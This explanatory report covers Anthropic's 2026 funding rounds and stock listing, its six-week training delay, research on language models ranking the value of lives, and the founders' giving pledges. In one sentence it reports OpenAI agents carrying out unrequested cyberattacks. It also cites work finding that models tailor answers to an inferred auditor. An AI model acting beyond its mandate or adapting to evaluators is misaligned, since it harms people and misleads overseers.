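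Anthropic wrote the prospectus for investors, and in that sense they did influence it. The prospectus may sound normal because the company was selling shares, and list every danger because lawyers have a reason to do so. Anthropic also warned buyers on the opening page about its duties as a public benefit corporation, so anyone who bought after reading that has a weaker complaint if the company later gives up profit for safety.

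### The six-week delay

On November 30, eleven days after its stock market debut, Anthropic announced that it was delaying training of its next model. The debut was the largest initial public offering on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

The delay covers pretraining, the first large stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a paragraph of the essay in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted to better protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve the model's alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" in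 such a close race.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the delay has a tiny effect on the pace of AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about one day for every two to three weeks of waiting. Before the big training run begins, Anthropic's other research continues, and researchers can keep running experiments and improving their methods. Lifland thinks the model behind the estimate slightly understates how long dangerous capabilities are postponed.

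Anthropic also announced an experiment that may matter more, in which it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this up throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The waiting period of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants legislators to consider would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

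Lifland's group wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible and then an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown, so it has a high standard for what counts as enough. The 2 to 3 days also reflect only the timing of dangerous capabilities. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could reduce risk even without postponing those capabilities.

Still, the estimate matters because if Anthropic's research hardly slows, the company probably gave up little commercially by delaying. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would now use the computing power for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that the company was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, which would be a real sacrifice. No public information rules out the first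 possibility, but the embedded evaluators should be able to check it.

Other explanations also fit the timing. In September, Amodei said that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, and that a swarm of OpenAI agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody asked for. Both developments made caution more urgent for reasons unrelated to money. According to the same commenter, OpenAI had also slowed down that autumn because of safety problems, so Anthropic was less likely to lose its position by waiting.

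The delay could even benefit Anthropic's business. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested after the first essay that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. Anthropic was also short of computing capacity in the third quarter, and chips not used for pretraining can serve paying customers. No one at Anthropic has cited a business benefit as a reason for the delay.

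In November, Anthropic held back a training run because its safeguards were not yet good enough, which is roughly what its old policy would have required. It did so by choice, however, and could proceed next time without breaking a promise.

### Would investors have to ask?

None of these cases offers public evidence that an investor demanded a weaker safety policy, though such a conversation would probably stay private. The lack of evidence also doesn't answer the critics' better argument, that executives can work out what investors want without being told. Anthropic has huge compute commitments and will probably need to raise money again. A long pause would slow its revenue growth while leaving most of its bills unchanged.

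Money can also make caution easier. A company with $30 billion of new cash can afford to lose the federal government as a customer, and one that has just completed a record listing can afford to wait six weeks. The effect depends on whether the company holds the money in reserve or has already committed it to contracts it can pay for only by growing rapidly. Anthropic has done both with its Series G and later funding.

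Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes does not. That is compatible with Amodei's claim that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, proposes a harder test for investors, which is whether the people who can stop a release would still have that authority after the company missed a revenue target. The slowdown in the third quarter came closest to such a test, and Anthropic delayed its next model soon afterwards. But its revenue still grew by nearly half in that quarter, so it has yet to choose between caution and growth when growth is weak.

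## Why did Elon Musk call Claude "misanthropic and evil"?

Musk replied on X to Anthropic's funding announcement on February 12, 2026, the day it appeared. He wrote that the company's AI "hates Whites & Asians, especially Chinese, heterosexuals and men", called this "misanthropic and evil", and told Anthropic to fix it. His reply drew at least a million views within hours, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk slams Anthropic AI models as 'misanthropic and evil'*. Anthropic does not seem to have answered him publicly.

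The Miami Herald lists earlier remarks by Musk about Anthropic, including a September 2025 post that winning "was never in the set of possible outcomes for Anthropic" and a January joke that its "fate is to be misanthropic". In February he also accused the company of stealing training data and hating Western civilization.

Musk had a commercial reason to attack Anthropic. He founded xAI, which makes the Grok models and competes with Anthropic for customers, staff and capital (several Series G investors also owned xAI shares). That is a reason to check his claim, but it doesn't make it false. He gave no evidence in the post, though part of his list resembles experimental results that had been circulating online for a year.

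### How researchers put a price on lives

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have consistent preferences. They showed each model two short descriptions of the world, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%, and asked which it would prefer. The model could answer only "A" or "B". They used 500 descriptions and 23 models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and asked each question ten times with the two descriptions in each order.

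From these choices they calculated a score, or utility, for every outcome. Their method treats each utility as a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability that a model picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the model should pick x about 76% of the time. The researchers adjusted the means and variances until the predicted choices matched the real ones. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the fitted scores correctly predicted 92% of choices they had held back, compared with about 50% for random answers.

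To compare groups of people, the researchers varied the number of lives saved. They fitted a curve for each group, U(N) = a ln(N) + b, where U is utility and N is the number of lives, and used the curves to calculate how many lives in one group had the same utility as one life in another. GPT-4o's answers implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives one atheist life. Among nationalities, it ranked Nigerians first and Americans last, with Chinese people in the middle. In a separate ranking of individuals' wellbeing, Musk came second to last, just ahead of Vladimir Putin.

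Because of the logarithm, small changes in the curves can change these ratios a lot. If two groups have the same slope a, and their curves differ in height by d, the ratio is e^(d/a). With d at 0.7 and a at 1, about two lives in one group equal one in the other. If a is only 0.3, because the model's preferences depend little on the number of lives, the same d gives a ratio of about ten to one. A large ratio can therefore come from a mild preference between groups combined with low sensitivity to the number of lives.

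The study's published ratios for nationality and religion are for GPT-4o, so they are not direct evidence about Claude.

### The tests that included Claude

Arctotherium (2025), a pseudonymous blogger, applied a similar method to newer models in October 2025 and found that most of them valued white people, men and US immigration officers less than others. The table gives the number of white lives that each model's answers treated as equal to one Black or South Asian life.

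| Model | Per Black life | Per South Asian life |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5 | 17 |
| GPT-5 | About 20 | About 20 |
| Grok 4 Fast | About 1 | About 1 |

Differences by sex were much smaller. Haiku 4.5 valued a man's life at about two-thirds of a woman's, and every model tested preferred saving women to saving men.

In November the same blogger tested how Claude ranked lives by political affiliation. Pirate Wires (2026), the online publication that carried both sets of results, summarised the answers as a strong preference for communists.

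These results come closest to supporting Musk's charge, but they support only the parts about white people and men. South Asians were the group Sonnet 4.5 valued most, which is hard to reconcile with hatred of Asians in general. None of the figures above concerns heterosexuals, and none shows Claude valuing Chinese people less. Other companies' models also rated white lives far below others, including GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, a Chinese model.

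Grok 4 Fast was the exception, and Arctotherium thought xAI had probably intended this. If so, the result supports Musk's view that developers can fix the problem. But xAI may have trained Grok to answer this kind of question evenly, in which case the result would be weaker evidence of how Grok treats people in other situations.

### Would different wording give different answers?

Haiku 4.5 valued "undocumented immigrants" more than any other immigration category and "illegal aliens" less than any except immigration officers, although the two phrases describe largely the same people. The model was probably responding to the tone of the words. The word "white" may also carry associations from political writing that have little to do with how Claude would treat a white person.

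A critic who reran part of the original study with its published code found that the wording of the question mattered too. The original options describe only the people who are saved. When the critic added the people who would die under each option, GPT-4o's ratio of American to Japanese lives fell from 6.2 to 1.7, and its ratio of Christian to atheist lives fell from 5.9 to 1.4. The order of the groups stayed the same.

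The critic argues that models may read each option as news. News that doctors have saved someone from malaria is simply good in Nigeria, where malaria is common, but in the United States it could also mean that malaria is spreading. A model could reasonably prefer the Nigerian news while valuing both lives equally. The study's first author replied that the researchers had meant the options to be read as news, and that spelling out the deaths describes a different situation. That is a fair defence of the method, but it weakens the claim that the ratios measure how much the model values a life.

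Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation in the conference version of their paper. Each model is free to assume its own starting state of the world, so scores from different models are not perfectly comparable.

They did test other changes in wording, and GPT-4o's scores stayed similar when they translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, or relabelled the options. Those checks show the answers are not random, but the changes were milder than the critic's.

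The order of the answers also matters. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no clear preference, it strongly favoured whichever option was labelled "B", while GPT-4o tended to pick "A". The researchers think models express indifference this way when they have to choose. For example, GPT-4o picked "A" in both orders when offered $3,000 or a car, but its choice didn't depend on the order when the sum was $1,000 or $10,000. Averaging the two orders turns such "A" or "B" answers into a tie, and the scores then predict the remaining choices better. This seems a good solution, and order effects are a weaker objection than wording.

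A third problem is that the models had to answer immediately. The first author said in the same discussion that letting a model reason before answering brought the ratios much closer to one. Any system trusted with decisions about people's lives would presumably reason first.

### Claude's behaviour in ordinary use

A forced choice between strangers' lives is very unlike most of what people ask Claude to do. The original study also included some open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. On these, the largest models named their highest-scoring option a little over 60% of the time. The scores therefore predict some free answers, but only to hypothetical questions.

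In November 2025, Anthropic had published a test closer to ordinary use. It used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 political topics. Each pair set the same task from a left-wing and a right-wing point of view, and the test measured how often a model's two replies were equally helpful. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

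Sonnet 4.5 produced an 18-to-1 ratio in one test and nearly even treatment in the other. These results are compatible because Anthropic's test covered political arguments, not the treatment of racial groups or men. Anthropic also designed its test and used Claude as the main grader, so it is weaker evidence than an outsider's test would be. Still, Grok scored slightly higher than Claude, which suggests the grading was not rigged in Anthropic's favour.

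Independent work makes both results harder to interpret. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, argue that the usual questionnaires, which tend to place leading models on the left, partly measure sycophancy, because a model adapts its answers to the person it infers is asking. They studied political questionnaires, but a list of odd choices between strangers' lives also looks like a test, so the same problem might affect it.

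In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for bias that a reader would not notice in a single conversation. They compared replies on matching topics from opposite political sides and identified seven kinds of technique that favoured one side. According to a summary from the Center for AI Safety, the research group behind the work, models often help with only one political angle or use different rhetoric for each. This is a serious finding, and a reason not to treat a score of 94% as proof that a model has no political bias. However, the main conclusion is about language models in general, and it concerns politics rather than race, sex or sexual orientation.

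The same group tests newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.3, for the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard*. The group asks each model to choose between pairs of well-known people, companies or countries, presenting each pair in both orders with reasoning turned off. Questions include which person the model trusts more and whose growing influence it would welcome. The dashboard can show whether Claude and Grok favour different politicians, but ranking famous people can't settle whether either model is biased against men or white people.

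Test conditions can also make a model look biased. When one writer reran a newspaper's test of political bias without its word limit, Claude gave one-sided answers to 16.7% of questions. Removing the rest of the newspaper's instructions cut this to 9.3%, and leaving out questions about fringe views cut it to zero. The tone of Claude's answers still leaned slightly centre-left.

The evidence supports a narrower charge than Musk's. In forced choices, some Claude models gave answers that valued white people and men less, and Anthropic had reason to investigate. The evidence does not show that Claude hated white people or men, or that it gave them worse help in ordinary use. The detailed results also come from models older than Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released shortly before Musk's post.

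### Can a developer fix this?

Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the preferences come mainly from training data, because models from different companies have more similar preferences as they become more capable. This would explain why Claude resembled other companies' models, and it makes a deliberate policy at Anthropic a less likely cause.

They also tried to change a model's preferences by training a small Llama model to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, in which another model answered as Americans with different ages, jobs, incomes and politics. The Llama model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and its political bias visibly fell. Because the citizens were simulated, this is a demonstration rather than a finished remedy, but Musk's demand was at least technically reasonable.

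### Musk becomes Anthropic's landlord

Less than three months after the post, on May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis owned by Musk's SpaceX. xAI was by then part of SpaceX, and the combined AI business took the name SpaceXAI. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 put the site's capacity at more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 Nvidia chips. According to SpaceX's prospectus, the price was $1.25 billion a month until May 2029.

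That comes to $15 billion a year, so the $30 billion from Series G would cover two years of rent. If the agreement ran its full term at that price, Anthropic would pay about $45 billion. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) reported from Anthropic's filings that later agreements for more capacity raised the possible total to $120.5 billion. That is a large item even among Anthropic's roughly $900 billion of compute commitments.

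Musk now said that nobody at Anthropic had "set off my evil detector". Analysts told Fortune (2026) that the deal had little to do with Anthropic itself. SpaceX was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of $1.75 trillion to $2 trillion, and a large, steady customer would look good in its prospectus. Anthropic was short of computing capacity, so both companies had good reasons to ignore Musk's insults.

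The arrangement gave Musk some power over a competitor. In July an X user pointed out that he could "kill" Anthropic by withdrawing the capacity. Musk replied that he would never cut the company off in a way that hurt it badly (Zimmermann, 2026, *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*). Anthropic has little protection beyond his word, because either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice, which is a short time to replace a data centre of that size.

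In the same reply, Musk wrote "I was clearly wrong about Anthropic" and called it the current leader in AI, taking back his prediction that it could not win. He praised its models' ability but did not mention bias, so he did not retract his February accusation. His remark about the evil detector came closer to a retraction, but it was about the people at Anthropic rather than Claude.

Musk's goodwill toward Anthropic did not last, despite the rent. In November he mocked the company's fears about AI and suggested that it might create the superintelligence it feared, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* (2026).

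## How rich did the round make the founders, and what have they promised to give away?

On paper, Series G raised the value of each founder's stake in Anthropic from about $3.4 billion to $6.2 billion. By the listing in November 2026, each founder's stake was worth about $20 billion. The founders have said they will give 80% of this away, but they can change their minds.

### What the stakes were worth

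When the round closed, Forbes's estimate of each co-founder's net worth stood at about $3.7 billion. Fortune (2026) repeated the figure in late January and noted that it did not reflect the talks then under way at a $350 billion valuation. Raising the estimate in proportion to the share price gives about $6.8 billion each.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, took the founders' holdings at the end of September 2026 from the ownership table in the prospectus. The holdings are almost equal, ranging from 231.8 million shares for Sam McCandlish, the chief architect, to 244.2 million for Tom Brown, the chief compute officer. Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah each hold between 240 million and 243 million. Together the seven own 1.69 billion shares, or about 10% of the company.

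The table below applies those holdings to earlier share prices, adjusted for the 10-for-1 split.

| Price | Per share | Average stake | All seven | 80% of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series F, September 2025 | $14.10 | $3.4 billion | $23.8 billion | $19.0 billion |
| Series G, February 2026 | $25.91 | $6.2 billion | $43.7 billion | $34.9 billion |
| Series H, May 2026 | $58.90 | $14.2 billion | $99.3 billion | $79.4 billion |
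| Listing, November 2026 | $83.00 | $20.0 billion | $139.9 billion | $111.9 billion |

Forbes's estimate was about 9% too high, assuming the founders held as many shares in January as in September. Series G accounts for only about a sixth of the founders' gains between September 2025 and the listing.

That assumption is the main weakness of the February figure. Founders who sold or gave away shares between February and September were richer in February than the table suggests. Any new grants in that period would make the February figure too high, but probably only slightly. Each holding includes 2.2 million options and 0.6 million stock units due to vest within 60 days, together about 1.2% of the total. The ownership table doesn't give the options' exercise price or include anything that vests later.

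A founder could not have converted $6.2 billion of stock into the same amount of cash. The round's price was for preferred shares, which are better protected than founders' shares. Founders also usually pay almost nothing for their shares, so nearly all the proceeds of a sale would be taxable gain. Even after the listing, the founders can't sell freely. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that their lock-up lasts up to 365 days from November 18, though it may end sooner, after results for the third quarter of 2027, and some shares may be eligible for release after about 180 days.

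The October filing named all seven founders as sellers in the listing. Anthropic (2026) put sales by all existing holders at 23.6 million shares, worth just under $2 billion. Even if the founders had sold all of those shares, that would have been only 1.4% of their stock.

### Why Benjamin Mann is not one of the seven

Benjamin Mann has been at Anthropic since it began, and many people call him a co-founder. Anthropic acknowledges this in its prospectus but uses the word only for members of Founder LLC, the company that holds the founders' 50.1% vote, and Mann is not a member. Anthropic nevertheless says it is "still fair" to call him a co-founder, according to *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026).

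Mann is not in the ownership table either, so the size of his stake is not public. The prospectus attributes the 80% pledge to the co-founders, and its definition of that term excludes him.

### What exactly did they promise?

Dario Amodei publicised the pledge on January 26, 2026, while Anthropic was still negotiating Series G. He wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of powerful AI, that "All of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of our wealth".

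The prospectus has a narrower version, which Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, quotes as a pledge by each founder to dedicate "80% of their personal equity in Anthropic to philanthropic causes". This leaves out the rest of their wealth, such as houses, other investments and perhaps cash from shares already sold. The difference is probably small today, because most of the founders' money must be in Anthropic stock, but it could grow as they sell. "Dedicate" is also looser than "donate", since a founder might claim to have dedicated shares by moving them to a private foundation years before any charity received the money.

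Neither version of the pledge is binding. The prospectus calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided the timing, amounts or recipients.

Amodei worried about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". He pointed out that Elon Musk's fortune of nearly $700 billion already exceeded John D. Rockefeller's at the height of the Gilded Age, before most of AI's economic effects had arrived. He thought the rich had an obligation to help, and regretted that many of them, especially in technology, had come to see philanthropy as fraudulent or useless. He cited as counterexamples the Gates Foundation and PEPFAR, the US government's HIV programme, which he credited with saving tens of millions of lives. He wrote that those leading the AI boom "should be willing to give away both their wealth and their power".

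If the founders keep the pledge, each will still have about 48 million shares, worth $4.0 billion at the listing price. That is more than Forbes's estimate of each founder's total wealth when Amodei published the essay.

### What the founders and employees have given

The clearest evidence of giving by a founder is a footnote to Amodei's holding, in which Lichtenberg found that 4.6 million of the shares listed under his name sit in donor-advised funds. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The donor gives up ownership and can take a tax deduction immediately, then recommends grants later, with no legal deadline for paying them out. These shares were worth about $380 million at the listing price, but they are only 1.9% of what Amodei would otherwise own. The table includes them because he still votes them, so it may omit gifts by other founders.

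Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that at least one co-founder also plans to donate to Trump Accounts, a federal savings programme for children (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*).

About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its share donation programme. For each share pledged, the company adds three for longer-serving employees and one for newer ones. Using a price of about $95 a share, TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged $23 billion of stock and that the company would add $53 billion. If those are the only two matching rates, longer-serving employees pledged about two-thirds of that $23 billion.

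Anthropic makes its contribution in new non-voting shares, which dilutes other stockholders. By TechCrunch's figures, they give up about 3.3% of the company. Weinberg drew attention to this cost in October in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, after prospective investors had seen it in the accounts as a non-cash expense. Someone who bought in Series G without knowing the terms could reasonably complain, though a generous match may help Anthropic recruit people who care about giving.

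Charities will have to wait for most of this money. Many employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, and the donor-advised funds can then hold the proceeds indefinitely. Adam Nash, who runs Daffy, a donor-advised fund provider that works with Anthropic, expects younger donors to give sooner because they can already see AI's effects. He may be right, though he has a business interest in saying so.

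### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

In October 2026, Anthropic announced a separate company fund and committed 5% of its shares to it, subject to stockholder approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The prospectus published eight days later records a contribution of 846.8 million shares, worth $70 billion at the listing price.

The board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises 50% above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the $83 listing price, which would put the first step at about $124.50 a share. At that price, 2% of the company would be worth roughly $42 billion. Stockholders would face further dilution only after a large gain, and only if the board approved it.

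Anthropic says the money could fund large donations to established charities and direct payments to particular groups of people. It says that helping workers who lose out to AI, for example, may require bolder approaches than the $200 million it has already committed to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs. Direct payments would respond to Amodei's worry about concentrated wealth more fully than grants to research institutes would.

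Who will choose the recipients is still unclear. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the company had not disclosed who would oversee the fund. A month later, Canelakes wrote that Anthropic had announced no timetable for grants and would give more details in the coming months. The fund is a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, so Anthropic's board presumably makes the final decision unless it delegates it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect most of the board, would have indirect influence.

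Anthropic, which still controls the $70 billion, chose this form over a tax-exempt charity to stay free to choose between kinds of giving. The form brings weaker outside supervision. A US private foundation must generally pay out about 5% of its assets a year and publish an annual return listing its grants, while an ordinary company doesn't have to do either.

The table puts the four commitments side by side, using TechCrunch's estimates for employees and the match.

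| Commitment | Share of the company | Value at $83 | Who gives up the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | 8.0% | $112 billion | The seven founders |
| Public Benefit Fund | 5.0% | $70 billion | All stockholders |
| Company match | 3.3% | $46 billion | All stockholders |
| Employees' pledges | 1.4% | $20 billion | Employees |

These add up to 17.7% of the company, or about $248 billion. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic puts the total at roughly 20%. The gap may come from errors in the employee estimates or from gifts that outsiders have not counted. The founders' pledge, which they can revoke, is the largest part of either total.

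For comparison, Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. But all of Anthropic's commitments are in its own stock, and the three covered by TechCrunch's estimate lost $12 billion in value over two days of trading after it was published.

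### Will the founders keep a promise nobody can enforce?

The obvious precedent is the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started in 2010. Its signatories promise to give away at least half their wealth during their lives or in their wills, which isn't legally binding either. In 2025 the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning think tank, found that Laura and John Arnold were the only living original signatories who had already given away half. Many of the others had grown richer faster than they gave, though some may still keep their word in their wills. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

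Anthropic's founders have promised a larger fraction, but with no deadline. Soskis thinks the AI donors may act with more urgency than earlier ones because they believe the technology is both extremely dangerous and very promising. A founder who expects AI to transform the economy within a few years has little reason to wait and give the money away in a will. Kaplan recalls that when he and Amodei were doctoral students with almost nothing to give, they discussed which charities do the most good. His account fits the company's early ties to effective altruism.

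Because of the lock-up, a lack of large gifts before late 2027 would be little evidence that the founders won't keep their pledge. But in the nearly ten months between the essay and the listing, they could probably have moved more of their shares out of their own control, as Amodei did with 4.6 million of his. They could also have signed a binding agreement. One reason to keep the pledge revocable is that a founder might want to respond to an unforeseen crisis, but that would justify leaving open who receives the money, not how much the founder gives.

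Spending the money well will also take time. Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches donors with scientific projects, said that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". Some recipients are already preparing. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, secured investments in 2026 to build a supply chain for the mobile phones those households need to receive the money.

### Giving away the wealth but not the power

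In his essay, Amodei asked the leaders of the AI boom to give up power as well as money, but the founders' arrangements do much less to give up power. Sataua explains that a founder stays in Founder LLC by keeping 2% of the Class A shares held at the listing. A founder could therefore give away 98% of those shares and still help cast the controlling vote. Donating shares doesn't necessarily mean giving up their votes either, since Amodei still votes the shares in his donor-advised funds.

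There is a good case for separating votes from ownership. If the founders lost control by giving away shares, the votes would pass to investors who have no obligation to put safety first, and the founders would have a strong reason to keep their shares. But this doesn't explain why Amodei needs to vote shares he no longer owns, although 4.6 million shares can hardly change a result.

A founder who moves $16 billion into a foundation and chooses its trustees still has a good deal of say over which research gets done and which charities grow.

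### Would the money compromise Anthropic's critics?

Some observers expect donations to increase most for charities connected to effective altruism, including groups working on AI safety. Several organisations that test Anthropic's models or criticise its policies are nonprofits in that field. If they came to depend on donations from Anthropic's founders and employees, they would have a reason to soften a critical report, even if no donor asked them to. Gifts of stock would strengthen that incentive, because a charity that holds Anthropic shares, or expects to receive more, would lose money if its findings pushed the price down.

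Some of the company's existing gifts are also close to its interests. It pledged $150 million to Claude Corps, which places early-career workers at nonprofits to help the organizations use AI. It also gave $40 million this year to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, which Canelakes classes as policy spending rather than charity. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, but that rule doesn't cover the company's other money or personal donations by founders and employees.

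Other gifts have little to do with AI. Anthropic pledged $50 million for Bay Area nonprofits through 2027, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank, two groups that help homeless people and a firefighters' toy programme. Global health and animal welfare groups also expect to benefit. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard he expects "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy and a large role for midsize donors. He also said effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's biggest backers, went to prison for fraud. Thousands of employees choosing separately threaten a critic's independence less than seven founders or one corporate fund.

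A grantmaker can put some distance between donors and critics of Anthropic by deciding on its own who gets the money. The most likely candidate is Coefficient Giving, which has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to causes including global health and AI safety. Dustin Moskovitz, who founded it with his wife, Cari Tuna, was an early investor in Anthropic. The couple moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally, but the nonprofit still has a financial interest in Anthropic's share price for as long as it keeps the shares. AI safety groups would be better protected if donors sold their stock first and committed several years of funding in advance, so that a group could not lose its next grant by publishing a critical report.

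## How did the round lead to the stock market listing of November 2026?

Anthropic was preparing for a possible listing before it raised the Series G. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had hired the law firm Wilson Sonsini to work on an initial public offering (IPO), which might come in 2026. Anthropic replied that it had not decided whether or when to go public. The report about the law firm looks right, since Anthropic named the same firm on the cover of its prospectus in October 2026.

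Events in February didn't indicate when Anthropic would list. The company offered employees a chance to sell shares privately, as a company might if it expected to stay private for a while. GIC, which led the round, buys stakes it plans to keep after a listing, so it had little reason to push for an early one.

### Could $30 billion have delayed a listing?

Companies usually go public to raise money and to let staff and early investors sell shares. Series G raised plenty of money, and the employee share sale met some of the demand to sell. Anthropic also didn't have to publish quarterly accounts while it was private, which was convenient because its reported losses were several times its operating losses.

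The round gave Anthropic two reasons to list soon. With another $30 billion, it could sign compute contracts that would cost far more than that, and few private investors can supply money on that scale. The new shareholders would also want to sell one day. Hardly any buyer could afford Anthropic at $380 billion, and competition regulators would probably have objected to those that could, so a listing was the only realistic way for all the shareholders to get their money out.

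Anthropic seems to have chosen to hurry, filing a draft prospectus on June 1, less than four months after Series G. It can't have been short of cash, because it had announced another $65 billion in funding four days earlier. A first prospectus with audited accounts normally takes months to prepare, so the work must have overlapped with the Series H negotiations and may have begun before Series G closed.

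### Series H

Anthropic announced Series H on May 28, 2026, at a post-money valuation of $965 billion. Investors put in more than twice as much as in Series G for a smaller stake in the company, about 6.7% instead of 7.9%. The valuation was 2.5 times February's, but the share price, at $589.01, was only 2.3 times as high.

Those figures imply that the fully diluted share count grew by about 172 million between the two rounds. By Forge's count, Series H investors bought 101 million of those shares at the full price. The $15 billion of Series G stock that Google and Amazon bought separately would account for another 58 million if they paid $259.14 a share. That would leave only about 13 million for employees and everyone else.

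As in earlier rounds, the announced total seems to include money invested earlier. Forge's figures add up to $65 billion only if they include $5.5 billion of stock priced at $20.93 and $50.48 a share, the prices in Amazon's notes. New investors therefore supplied about $59.5 billion. Forge works partly from company charters, which list the shares a company may issue, so some of the cheap stock may have been set aside for notes that Amazon had not yet converted.

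At least eleven of the financial investors in Series G bought again, including Coatue, Dragoneer, Iconiq and Sequoia. The memory chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix also invested, so Anthropic again took money from companies that stood to gain from its spending.

### From the draft to the public prospectus

A confidential filing lets a company answer questions from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, before competitors can read its accounts. Anthropic (2026) said the June filing gave it "the option to go public" once the SEC had finished its review. The company had not yet set a price or a number of shares.

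By August, Anthropic had a rough plan to list in late September or early October, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that the company was also working on a plan to let existing shareholders sell some stock in the offering and was considering unusually long lock-ups. SpaceX and the chip company Cerebras had not let existing shareholders sell in their listings earlier that year.

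In September, Anthropic split its stock 10 for 1. Each share became ten, each worth a tenth as much, so the value of investors' holdings didn't change. A split mainly makes a single share cheaper to buy. Without it, the listing price would have been $830 a share.

On September 29, Reuters reported on a draft of the prospectus it had obtained, which gave outsiders their first look at the compute commitments. Anthropic published the prospectus on October 26. US rules require a company to publish its prospectus at least 15 days before its roadshow, the formal meetings where it markets the shares, but allow earlier private talks with large investors. Anthropic launched its roadshow on November 10, exactly 15 days after publication.

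The timing was poor because the Nasdaq had recorded its steepest one-day fall in 19 months on November 5, after large Democratic gains in the midterm elections raised fears of tighter rules on AI and data centres. The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026), a Reuters report, also reported that investors doubted AI spending would pay off, with interest rates high and debt costs rising.

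### Why the same offer was worth $1.02 trillion and $1.4 trillion

Anthropic and some existing holders offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. At $78 a share, the company would be worth $1.02 trillion according to The Straits Times, and about $1.4 trillion according to *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation* (Dina, 2026).

Both figures are correct. The lower one counts only outstanding shares, meaning those that people would own once the offering closed, and the higher one counts fully diluted shares. If a company has 100 shares outstanding and its staff and lenders hold rights to 40 more, a price of $10 a share values it at $1,000 on the first count and $1,400 on the second.

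Dividing Anthropic's two valuations by $78 a share gives about 13.1 billion shares outstanding and 18 billion fully diluted. The difference of nearly 5 billion is mostly employees' options and restricted stock, plus the shares Amazon could get by converting its remaining notes. Those notes probably account for about a third of the difference.

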